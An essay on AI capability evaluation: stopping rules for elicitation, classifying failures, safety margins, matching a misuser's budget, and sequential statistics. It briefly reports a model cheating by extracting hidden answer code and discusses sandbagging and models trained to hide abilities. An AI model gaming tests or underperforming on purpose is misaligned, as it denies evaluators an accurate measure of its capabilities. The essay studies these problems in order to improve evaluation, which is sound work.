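Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should finish by reading every test run that scored below the maximum and describing why it failed. They should then declare that any safety margin they added for later improvements is large enough. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, so another team probably could not do much better on the test set.

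METR limits the second declaration in a footnote. Evaluators only have to warrant that no known approach would predictably bring a large gain within a week. They don't have to rule out that another team might find such a gain by trying 100 strategies. In METR's companion protocol, the test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Evaluators can honestly sign such a statement, whereas they couldn't honestly promise that no improvement exists. But if a model has millions of users, they will try far more than 100 strategies, and the declaration offers little protection against one that succeeds by luck.

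Outside evaluators may not know enough to declare on their own that elicitation can stop. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks against underestimating the model relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not missed any elicitation technique. OpenAI is a reasonable source because it knows its model best, but relying on it means that the company under evaluation vouches for part of the evaluation. Developers took part in 12 of the 15 evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the latest of them on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

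METR therefore suggests having a second team test the declaration by trying to improve the score significantly. If Tern's second team worked for two weeks and gained only two networks, the first team's claim would look much stronger, though less so if the second team came from the same office and tried the same kinds of prompt.

METR came close to such a check in February 2026, using scaffolds that other companies had built. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between METR's simple scaffolds and two heavily engineered commercial tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which many people had suspected would do better. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's scaffold, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's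 scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

The check was incomplete. The METR researcher who ran it used plain GPT-5, not the version OpenAI had adapted for Codex, and thought that small changes to the two commercial tools, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might improve performance moderately. A moderate gain is compatible with METR's declaration, which concerns dramatic gains.

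On other tasks the choice of scaffold matters much more. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants. With tasks and conditions held the same, changing the scaffold shifted a single model's measured accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. METR saw smaller effects of this kind when it moved its tests to different software. Two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher under the old system (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A team can't know in advance whether its tasks will be sensitive to the scaffold, so it has some reason to try at least one that differs in design from its own before it declares that no easy gain remains.

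### Who decides that a failure is "real"

Deciding when to stop depends on sorting failures correctly, and METR's guidelines offer some help. Under these guidelines, an attentive person should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure in the model's behaviour without specialist knowledge. The failure should occur repeatedly and mostly in the same direction, and evaluators should be able to train an AI model (GPT-4, at the time) to recognise it. A third party can also read the test runs to confirm that every recorded failure has an explanation and belongs to a class that the stopping rule allows evaluators to leave unfixed.

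Even so, the categories are hard to separate. METR lists giving up on a task with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a trade-off. Suppose that in nine of Tern's 55 remaining failures it tries one password, fails and ends the run. Two people reading the same records could disagree about whether Tern reaches the threshold of 50. If one thinks the model quit early for no good reason, they would count the nine runs as successes and raise the score from 45 to 54. The other might think it couldn't come up with a second way in, and leave the score at 45.

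If the score drops significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of manipulation. This catches a developer that throws out successes, but not one that labels a fixable failure as real, because the score then stays the same. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can therefore easily do so by mislabeling failures, perhaps without noticing.

Such decisions can change a result greatly. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The disputed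 runs were successes rather than failures, but the problem is the same, because how the evaluators classified a limited number of runs mattered more than anything else they measured.

Some spurious failures also go unnoticed because they look like ordinary failures. METR had been publishing results from its 170 tasks since March 2025. When it revised the tasks for the January 2026 edition, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. Some of these faults would have made models look more capable and others less capable.

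The most serious weakness is the definition of a "real" failure as one that evaluators see no obvious way to fix. METR notes that the cause may be a scaffold that isn't sophisticated enough, so the label depends as much on the team's skill as on the model's limits. Even when acting in good faith, an inexperienced team will find more "real" failures than an experienced one, reach the stopping condition sooner and report a lower score.

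*The Elicitation Game* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to hide an ability, so they knew it was there, and then tried to bring it out again. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training worked for the models whose ability was hardest to recover. An evaluator who used only prompts would probably have concluded that those models lacked the ability. Because the researchers hid the ability deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often prompting misses abilities in ordinary models. It does suggest testing a failure by briefly training the model on a few examples of the step it gets wrong. If the failure disappears at once, the model probably already had the ability, whereas months of training might teach it something new.

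Outside evaluators often lack the access to do this, and their readers have even less. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, reviewing how fast the company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to keep confidential information from competitors. That review covered the pace of development, not the classification of failures, but a public check of Tern's records could face the same obstacle because the records would contain working methods for breaking into networks.

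Evaluators can make the classification more trustworthy without publishing the records. Two people can sort the failed runs independently, ideally without knowing how close the score is to the threshold, and the report can state how often they disagreed. The report can also give the score with the disputed runs counted both ways, much as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tern's result would then be 45 to 54 solved networks. The developer's own threshold lies inside that range, so the developer would have to justify releasing the model without extra checks.

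## Matching effort to a misuser's means and allowing for later gains

Suppose reviewers rule against Tern in the nine disputed runs, so its score on the new networks stands at 45. A criminal gang that wanted to use Tern could keep trying after the evaluators had stopped. If the evaluators want to match the gang's effort before they stop, they have to apply at least as much skill, money, computation and time as the gang plausibly could.

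UK AISI distinguishes misusers by their technical skill at elicitation, their access to computation, and their knowledge of the field, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, developers have to match their testing to the model's expected use as well as to its potential misusers. If businesses will connect Tern to expensive security software, the evaluators should test it with that software even if the gang couldn't afford it.

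### From a gang's budget to a testing budget

The gang in the earlier example had two months and $20,000. Suppose its three members would spend $5,000 on improving Tern beforehand and $15,000 on running it against a company. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) also separates the computation used to prepare an agent from the computation it uses during an attack. Preparation helps with every later target, whereas each attack needs its own runs.

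| Resource | The gang | The evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Three people for two months, about 1,000 hours | Two engineers for three months, about 1,000 hours |
| Skill | Competent programmers with some experience of break-ins | The same, plus a professional network tester |
| Preparation | $5,000 for better prompts, tools and training | $5,000 in total |
| Attack | $15,000 against one company | $15,000 for each network they test in full |
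| Access | The public version of Tern, which often refuses | A helpful-only version |

Evaluators can easily get the attack budget wrong, because the gang needs to break into only one company. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI paid for 50 million tokens, $15,000 buys 1,500 runs. If the evaluators spread the same sum over all 100 networks, each network gets 15 runs. If Tern has a 0.2% chance of breaking into a network on each run, 15 independent runs have about a 3% chance of at least one success, and 1,500 have about a 95% chance.

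Matching the gang on every network would cost $1.5 million. The evaluators could instead pick ten of the 55 unsolved networks at random and spend the full $15,000 on each. If Tern got into four of the ten, they would estimate that it could get into about 22 of the 55, for a total of 67 with the 45 already solved. Ten networks give only a rough estimate, but even at 12%, the low end of the 95% confidence interval, Tern would get into six or seven more networks and pass the threshold of 50.

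The gang might not get 1,500 tries against a real company. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that remember earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. Against the second kind, the gang has to practise elsewhere and then attack once. The evaluators should therefore allow repeated runs only where the gang could repeat its attempts.

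Even a small budget can improve an agent's results. Wei and colleagues gave an imagined attacker the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, which comes to $24 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The attacker had a freely available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and no outside help, but could let the agent try more often or for longer, rewrite its own prompts, reorganise its workflow, or train on its own successful solutions. On hacking exercises from a contest for high-school students, this raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, so an agent that had solved ten tasks would now solve at least 14. The test set had only 36 tasks, all fairly easy, but evaluators who skip these steps can't claim to have tested what even a hobbyist could achieve.

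OpenAI matched its effort to a much richer adversary before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's best methods to train gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, they used the score on one set of exercises to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

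In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. The modified model was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI's staff know more about training such models than most people with a million dollars do, so the test probably covered the attacker they described, at least with the methods of 2025.

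Evaluators can't set a budget to match a misuser whose means they can't estimate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a nation state, whose abilities are secret.

### Why a matched budget goes out of date

Suppose the price of a run halves within a year, so that the gang's $15,000 buys 3,000 runs instead of 1,500. On a network where each run has a 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 53% to 78%. If somebody also publishes a scaffold that doubles the chance per run, the overall chance rises to 95%, even though the gang is no richer or more skilled. The evaluators should therefore put a date on their budget and state it in runs, tokens and hours as well as dollars, so that others can recalculate it.

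Developers can also repeat the test. Redwood Research points out that when others publish better scaffolds or training methods, a red team can use them just as a lone terrorist can. A red team that was ahead should therefore stay ahead, provided it reruns its tests as methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can add restrictions if a new test reveals a danger. If OpenAI discovered a new danger in gpt-oss, it couldn't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

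Evaluators often have advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a helpful-only version of the model or the ability to train it further. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gains those advantages too. Experts believed in 2024 that determined states could steal weights from leading developers, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

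### Adding a safety margin

A safety margin is an allowance that evaluators add to a measured score for gains that may come after the test. They clear the model only if

measured score + margin < threshold

Adding a margin of eight networks raises Tern's score from 45 to 53, so the developer has to add the extra checks. The developer could get the same result by leaving the score alone and lowering the threshold from 50 to 42. A developer can also make each task easier to pass. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as met once the model had passed half the tasks. The European Code's risk tiers include margins, according to an *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

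The size of a margin is harder to justify. In an experiment meant to inform that choice, METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. The model solved about 5% before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools, and about 30% afterward. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%.

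The first gain shows why evaluators should test a model only after competent training. The second is closer to what a margin has to cover, but METR could not distinguish it from chance. Each score had an error of about six points either way. If the errors were independent, the eight-point gain would have an error of about 8.5 points, so the data would be consistent with a gain of anywhere from zero to 16 points. For Tern, a margin of 16 points would give 61.

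METR said its estimate might be too low because it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, it left several obvious techniques untried, and few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The eight-point gain is therefore a poor basis for a small margin today, especially on tasks as different from METR's as breaking into networks.

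A margin also has to cover a stated period. METR's allowance covers improvements by outsiders as well as those the developer makes before the next round of tests. METR sometimes states this allowance in words. In its evaluation of GPT-5, it concluded that even "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to create two of the risks it had studied. When METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that the new model was within that allowance. A verbal margin is easy to apply to a successor, but people may disagree about whether a given step is incremental.

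### Where "5 to 20 times" comes from

UK AISI's statement that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more training computation appears to go back to a review of AI research up to 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different tasks. They expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with a technique, and would have needed C′ to reach it without the technique, then the compute-equivalent gain is

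C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, did better on some tests than GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, the gain from using tools was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques gave a gain of more than five, and some gave more than 20. These were mostly lower bounds, so "between five and twenty" is a loose summary. One technique gave a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but no improvement on many other language tests.

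The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers of new techniques tend to report the tests on which their techniques do best. A gain can also look enormous because extra training barely helps on a test. For one mathematics test, a fitted curve gave a gain of 1.2 million, which the researchers thought implausible. The measure has no meaning for many agent scaffolds, because no amount of training would let a bare model run code or browse the web. The researchers also suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, so evaluators can't simply multiply the gains.

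To turn a compute-equivalent gain into a margin, evaluators also need to know how much the score improves with extra training. Suppose Tern's score rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation, gaining ten networks for each tenfold increase. A compute-equivalent gain of five is then worth 10 × log₁₀(5), or about seven networks, and a gain of 20 is worth about 13. Tern's adjusted score would be 52 or 58, respectively.

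Even this calculation probably counts some improvements twice, because the review compared models with and without techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, and Tern's evaluators have already used both. The margin should cover only improvements still to be found. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to use the same unit to predict later improvements, but described their work as incomplete and full of guesswork.

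More recent measurements use other units and depend heavily on the starting point. In 2025, Wei and colleagues made cheap improvements to a basic agent. In 2026, METR started from scaffolds that already worked well and found no significant gain from switching to Claude Code or Codex. Earlier trials with three other models had shown no major improvement either. The next public scaffold may therefore add little, on average, to a well-tested model. But the average can mislead, since Starace found differences of up to 28 points between scaffolds on GAIA. The evaluators can't tell from a 2023 figure which case applies to Tern, but the gain from their own last round of work was at least measured on the right model and tasks.

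### What has to be true for a failure to set a limit

A margin allows for later improvements only if the original test was sound. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that evaluators must make before treating a model's failures as evidence of safety. They must assume that they have thought of the relevant ways the model could cause harm and that their tasks measure skills it would need to do so. If Tern could get into real companies by a route that the simulated networks don't contain, its score is a poor measure of the danger. The evaluators must also assume that they have brought out enough of the model's ability.

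Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers may be able to justify this last assumption for human misusers, because evaluators can have better access than the public and know roughly what resources they are trying to match. If the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, there are no human resources to match, and evaluators have to get close to the model's true limit. They say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done so.

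Redwood Research similarly argues that evaluators assessing the risk from a human misuser need only compare their own labour and skill with the misuser's, but those who want to know what the model itself might do must show that it wasn't performing below its ability. They often try to ensure this by training the model on the kind of task being tested. Redwood says the argument for this method depends on three claims: a model that underperforms in the final test also does so in training, the training penalises it for this, and the penalty removes the behaviour.

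Each part can fail without any intent by the model. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a weakness may appear only in the other five. Human graders may not recognise a good solution that no human would have thought of. A model that learns from human examples may copy human methods when others would suit it better. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training by reward strengthens only strategies that the model tries, so it can miss good ones.

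Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. A halt is a severe penalty when, by their own account, nobody can yet justify these assumptions adequately for autonomous systems. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the threat of a halt, because readers could see, for example, that Tern's result depends on the simulated networks resembling real ones.

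### Models that underperform on purpose

Training against underperformance is hardest to rely on when a model holds back deliberately and only on the tasks that matter most. It is more likely to correct a model that holds back on many tasks. Redwood Research suggests looking for indirect signs, such as a score below the trend from earlier models, or failure on easy tasks when the model solves harder ones of the same kind. These signs are weak for abilities whose normal pattern nobody knows. Redwood also argued that models could barely reason their way to deliberate, selective underperformance, but that assumption is much less safe now that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments.

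A more direct check is to hide a known ability in a model and test whether the evaluators can recover it, as in *The Elicitation Game*. Tern's developer could do something similar with networks that Tern is known to solve. If the evaluators recovered only half of the hidden successes, a failure on the real test would be weak evidence that Tern lacks the ability.

Success in such an exercise would be reassuring but not conclusive. Redwood notes that a model might hold back for different reasons, or in a different way, than one that people have prepared to hold back. The exercise also covers only abilities that the researchers already know how to bring out, and a sufficiently capable model might underperform there too.

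### Whether any practical effort is enough

Some people in AI safety go further and claim that no realistic effort by evaluators can rule an ability out. Researchers spent years finding uses for BERT, a language model from 2018, but developers now replace their best models within months. By the time evaluators have learned to use one model well, they are working on the next. Any test may also miss whole families of techniques. Models trained to reason at length before answering, for example, became public only in late 2024. Testing cannot refute the claim that Tern would solve 90 networks after four years of work by a strong team.

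This seems right as a point about proof, but a forecast can be good enough for the developer to decide whether to add identity checks and monitoring for the coming year. That decision doesn't require knowing what Tern could do after four years of work by a strong team. The evaluators could estimate the range of scores that a given misuser might reach within the year, and agree beforehand to treat the model as dangerous if the 95th percentile reaches the threshold. Suppose they expect later work to add six networks to Tern's 45, with a 5% chance that it adds 15 or more. The 95th percentile is then 60, so the developer adds the checks and monitoring. The developer could have gone without them only if Tern had scored below 35.

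Such a forecast is only as reliable as the evidence about how elicitation improves. A modest margin is enough if new techniques usually add a few points to a model's score, but if one occasionally makes a model several times more capable, the margin has to be so large that it would flag almost every model. Evaluators can find out which case is closer to the truth by retesting old models with new methods and comparing the gains with their predictions.

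Barnett and Thiergart object that forecasters have no such track record yet, and may see few generations of models before one is dangerous. This objection is serious for autonomous systems, where one mistaken forecast could do great harm. In the gang's case, the evaluators can start building a record by testing Tern again in six months with whatever the public is using by then. Until they have one, they have little reason to choose a margin as small as the five networks between Tern and its threshold.

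## Statistical rules for ending repeated trials

Tern's score of 45 would be uncertain even if nobody built a better scaffold, because it comes from one run at each of 100 networks. Another 100 networks of the same kind might have given 40 or 52. Suppose the evaluators freeze the prompt, tools and scaffold, and use a program to generate as many new networks as they like. The developer restates its threshold as a success rate of 50% over all networks of this kind. The evaluators must then decide how many networks Tern should attempt before they judge whether its success rate is above or below 50%.

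### Why stopping at a good moment misleads

A significance test starts with a hypothesis, for instance that Tern solves exactly half of all such networks. It calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%. If they test a true hypothesis once, they have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

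Someone who tests after every batch of data, and stops at the first significant result, gives chance several opportunities. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often this produces a false positive when two treatments are equally good. With five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the rate is 14%. With ten it is 19%, with 1,000 it is 53%, and with unlimited testing a false positive is certain. (Five independent tests would give 23%. The rate is lower here because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones.)

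In about half of these errors, Tern looks weaker than it is. If Tern's true rate is 50%, a developer that tests up to five times and stops as soon as Tern looks significantly weaker will wrongly clear it about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single test. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. In a survey of 40 cancer trials that Pocock reports, researchers examined the results of 33 while the trial was still running, and most had no agreed rule for ending early. Checking results early does no harm if the evaluators finish the planned runs whatever they see.

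### Twelve tosses and two p-values

The effect of a stopping rule on a p-value can seem paradoxical. Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads.

If the plan was to toss 12 times, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives three tails or fewer:

(1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 2¹² ≈ 7.3%

If the plan was to toss until the third tail, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin needs at least 12 tosses. That happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails:

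(1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹ ≈ 3.3%

The tosses are the same, but only the second result is significant at the 5% level. *The likelihood principle*, a textbook chapter that draws on a 1976 article by Lindley and Phillips, uses this example to contrast significance tests with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability for each possible bias of the coin, and updates it by how well each bias predicts the data. If θ is the probability of heads, the probability of the data is 220 × θ⁹(1−θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1−θ)³ under the second. The constants cancel in the update, so both plans lead to the same conclusion. With a prior that treats every bias as equally likely, the probability that the coin favours tails is 4.6%.

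On this view, evaluators can stop whenever they like, provided they report all their data. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, urged medical researchers to analyse their trials this way. He was reviewing a book by Peter Armitage, who agreed, in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule.

The mathematics is right, but statisticians disagree about its implications. Phenomenal World's *Who cares about stopping rules?* (2018) quotes the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who consider the coin example a decisive objection to significance tests. Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013) defends the tests by arguing that a stopping rule changes how often a procedure misleads people, which is a fact about the procedure and not about anyone's intentions.

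Tern's case favours the defenders. If the evaluators start with a flat prior, their 95% interval will be nearly the same as the ordinary one. So if Tern's true rate is 50% and they stop as soon as the interval excludes 50%, they will be wrong about as often as Pocock calculated. A Bayesian can answer that 50% is only one of many possible rates, and that the stated probabilities are right on average over all the rates in the prior. That is a good answer if the prior is right, but the developer and the owners of the networks may not agree on one. *Evidence‐Based Approaches to Quality Improvement*, a review of adaptive medical trials, describes the question as unsettled and recommends simulating a design beforehand to see how often it errs. Tern's evaluators could simulate a model with a true rate of exactly 50% and publish how often their rule would clear it.

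### A number of runs fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of runs beforehand and test once at the end. To calculate the number, evaluators need the smallest difference they care about, the false-positive rate they will accept, and the probability with which they want to detect a real difference of that size, called the power. For a success rate, the formula is

n = [ (a√(p₀(1−p₀)) + b√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

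Here p₀ is the threshold and p₁ is a lower rate at which the evaluators want to be able to clear the model. The constant a is 1.96 for a 2.5% risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold, and b is 1.28 for 90% power. With p₀ = 50% and p₁ = 40%, the evaluators need about 260 networks. They can clear Tern if it solves 114 or fewer, but not if it solves 118, even though 118 of 260 is 45%, which is below the threshold.

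Tern's earlier score suggests that its true rate may be near 45%, in which case this test would clear it only about one time in three. The evaluators would need about 1,050 networks to detect a rate of 45% with 90% power, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. This would still cost only $10,500 at $10 a run, but the cost could be prohibitive for tasks that take many hours or need human graders.

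### Boundaries for planned looks

If Tern solved only five of the first 100 networks, it would be wasteful to run the other 160. A group sequential test lets evaluators check the results a set number of times and stop early if the evidence is strong enough. At each look they calculate

Z = (observed rate − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

and stop if Z is beyond a boundary. In a single test at the 5% level, the boundary is 1.96 in either direction. With five looks, Pocock's boundary is 2.41 at every look, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls. As DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give it, the boundary at look k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k).

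Suppose Tern's evaluators plan five looks, one after every 60 networks. They clear Tern if Z falls below the negative boundary.

| Networks attempted | Solved | Z | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22 | −2.07 | −2.41 | −4.56 |
| 120 | 49 | −2.01 | −2.41 | −3.23 |
| 180 | 76 | −2.09 | −2.41 | −2.63 |
| 240 | 100 | −2.58 | −2.41 | −2.28 |

Someone using the ordinary limit of 1.96 would have cleared Tern after 60 networks. Under either set of boundaries, the evaluators continue to the fourth look, clear Tern there, and skip the last 60 networks.

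The two boundaries can also lead to different conclusions from the same data. Pocock illustrates his method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, in which tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one and 23 of 67 on the other. At the fifth look the difference was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not by his stricter standard, so he called it interesting but inconclusive. Its Z of 2.06 would just have passed O'Brien and Fleming's final boundary of 2.04, so researchers who chose the boundary after seeing the data could have reached either conclusion.

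Real looks rarely come at even intervals. DeMets and Lan describe a trial of the drug propranolol in 3,837 heart-attack patients, whose monitoring board planned seven looks by the calendar. At the sixth, Z was 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23, and after long discussion the board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the boundaries assumed equal numbers of deaths between looks. Lan and DeMets then developed a method in which researchers fix only how quickly they use up the 5% risk of a false positive. One such schedule is

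risk used so far = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

where t is the share of the planned data already in. Halfway through, the researchers have used 3.1 of the 5 percentage points, however many looks they took. People could abuse this freedom by timing looks to follow a promising trend, and in the worst case the false-positive rate doubles.

Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test sets no maximum number of observations. It continues until the data favour one of two hypotheses strongly enough. For Tern, the hypotheses might be rates of 40% and 50%, and if the true rate is 45%, the test could run for a very long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the lack of a maximum is why Wald's test never became common in medicine.

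### Intervals valid at any stopping time

Evaluators who don't want to plan their looks at all can use an anytime-valid confidence interval. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one fixed sample size. With an anytime-valid interval, there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate stays inside at every sample size, however long the test goes on. After n runs and s successes, one such interval consists of every rate p for which

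(n + 1) × C(n, s) × pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ > 0.05

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s runs out of n. Without the factor n + 1, the left side is simply the probability of s successes if the true rate is p. Its inverse behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out of the interval.

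To check whether Tern's success rate could still be 50%, the evaluators put p = 0.5 into the formula. After 240 networks and 100 successes, the left side is 0.44, so they can't yet clear the model. If Tern keeps succeeding at the same rate, the left side will be 0.21 after 300 networks and 0.047 after 420, when they can clear it. The interval after 300 networks runs from about 32% to 51%, compared with 36% to 47% for an ordinary interval. It is wider because it allows the evaluators to stop for any reason, including a budget cut or pressure from a manager.

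### Stopping early on a leaderboard

Two works from 2026 apply such rules to AI models. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a Pocock-style test on stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. The test starts with 600 examples, adds 100 at a time and checks after each batch whether a stopping criterion is met.

When comparing two models, evaluators can stop once one is significantly better, or once the difference is within a margin too small to matter. For a single model, they can stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough, or once the score is confidently above or below a threshold. They can also stop for futility, when a meaningful difference has become unlikely, or for diminishing returns, when more examples barely narrow the interval. Tern's evaluators would want the threshold criterion, since the exact score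 matters less to them than whether it is above or below 50%.

Stopping when the interval reached 2.5 points on either side of the score used 80% fewer examples than running the whole benchmark. (The paper's summary calls this a "2.5-point CI width", but the full interval is five points wide.) An interval of three points either way needed about 15% of the examples, and one of 1.5 points about half. The diminishing-returns rule used 44% fewer examples and widened the interval by only about 0.13 points either way. In another experiment, Arviv and colleagues stopped testing any model once they could be confident that it scored below 60 points, and stopped testing the others when the interval reached two points either way. This used 30% of the examples, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule.

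They also compared their method with a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Across 1,000 pairs of leading models, the fixed sample identified the better model in 55% of pairs and the sequential test in 76%. The sequential test had an advantage because it could continue through all 14,400 examples when a pair was close. Still, the comparison shows that a small fixed sample can leave many comparisons unsettled, and that using more data for close pairs is a sensible way to allocate a testing budget.

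With Pocock's boundary, the statistical guarantee holds only up to the number of looks fixed in advance, so an evaluator who adds more batches after the last planned look loses it. Arviv and colleagues write that a user can stop for any reason without losing the guarantee, but their list of assumptions implies this limit.

### How optstop decides

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the method behind optstop, the AISI tool for ending repeated trials. It is meant for tests with many tasks and several runs of each, such as 200 networks with ten runs per network. Ten runs reveal little about a single network, so the tool combines information across all of them in a hierarchical Bayesian model. For pass/fail results, the model is

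ηᵢ = μ + σzᵢ

θᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηᵢ))

sᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

In this model, θᵢ is Tern's chance of success on network i, and sᵢ is its number of successes in nᵢ runs there. The first line places each network on a scale of difficulty with average μ and spread σ, where zᵢ is the network's own deviation, drawn from a standard normal distribution. μ has a normal prior centred on a 50% chance of success, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and σ has an exponential prior with mean 1. If a network has only a few runs, the model pulls its estimate towards the average of the others.

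The tool regularly recalculates a 97% credible interval for the average success rate. It applies two stopping rules:

- Precision: stop when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluators chose, for example 5 percentage points. An interval from 43% to 47% would end the test, and one from 41% to 48% would not.
- Stabilisation: fit a straight line through the most recent widths, and stop when its slope is close to zero and is not getting steeper.

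The second rule can end a test while the interval is still wide, so a reader needs to know which rule applied. AISI has the tool record the reason for every stop. Evaluators can also use the tool in "shadow mode", where they complete every planned run and the tool only records where it would have stopped.

Pilditch used shadow mode for the main test, which covered nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty on public benchmarks, with about 2,000 planned trials in each. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores at the early stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. Savings were largest for continuous scores, because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail. Among pass/fail tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 318 trials on hard mathematics problems, where it succeeded about 5% of the time.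 GPT-4o needed 815 on graduate-level science questions, where it was right about half the time and its results varied more.

It is easier to guarantee that an interval is narrow than that it contains the true rate. In a simulation with known success rates, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and variation between tasks, and says that the tool guarantees narrow intervals but not how often they contain the true rate. A developer that wants to clear Tern because the interval ends at 49% should therefore allow for more error than the tool reports.

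The Bayesian argument for stopping at will also applies only partly, because it requires a prior fixed before the data came in. The model for the whole group has such a prior, but for single tasks optstop adjusts the prior as results arrive. Pilditch argues that this adjustment has almost vanished by the time a task has had enough runs to stop.

### A precise score for the wrong set-up

All these rules assume a fixed set-up, and calculations on the results of one set-up cannot show that a better one exists. Tern's first plain prompt solved 18 of 100 networks. The rules could have ended the test there, with a precise score less than half of what Tern later achieved.

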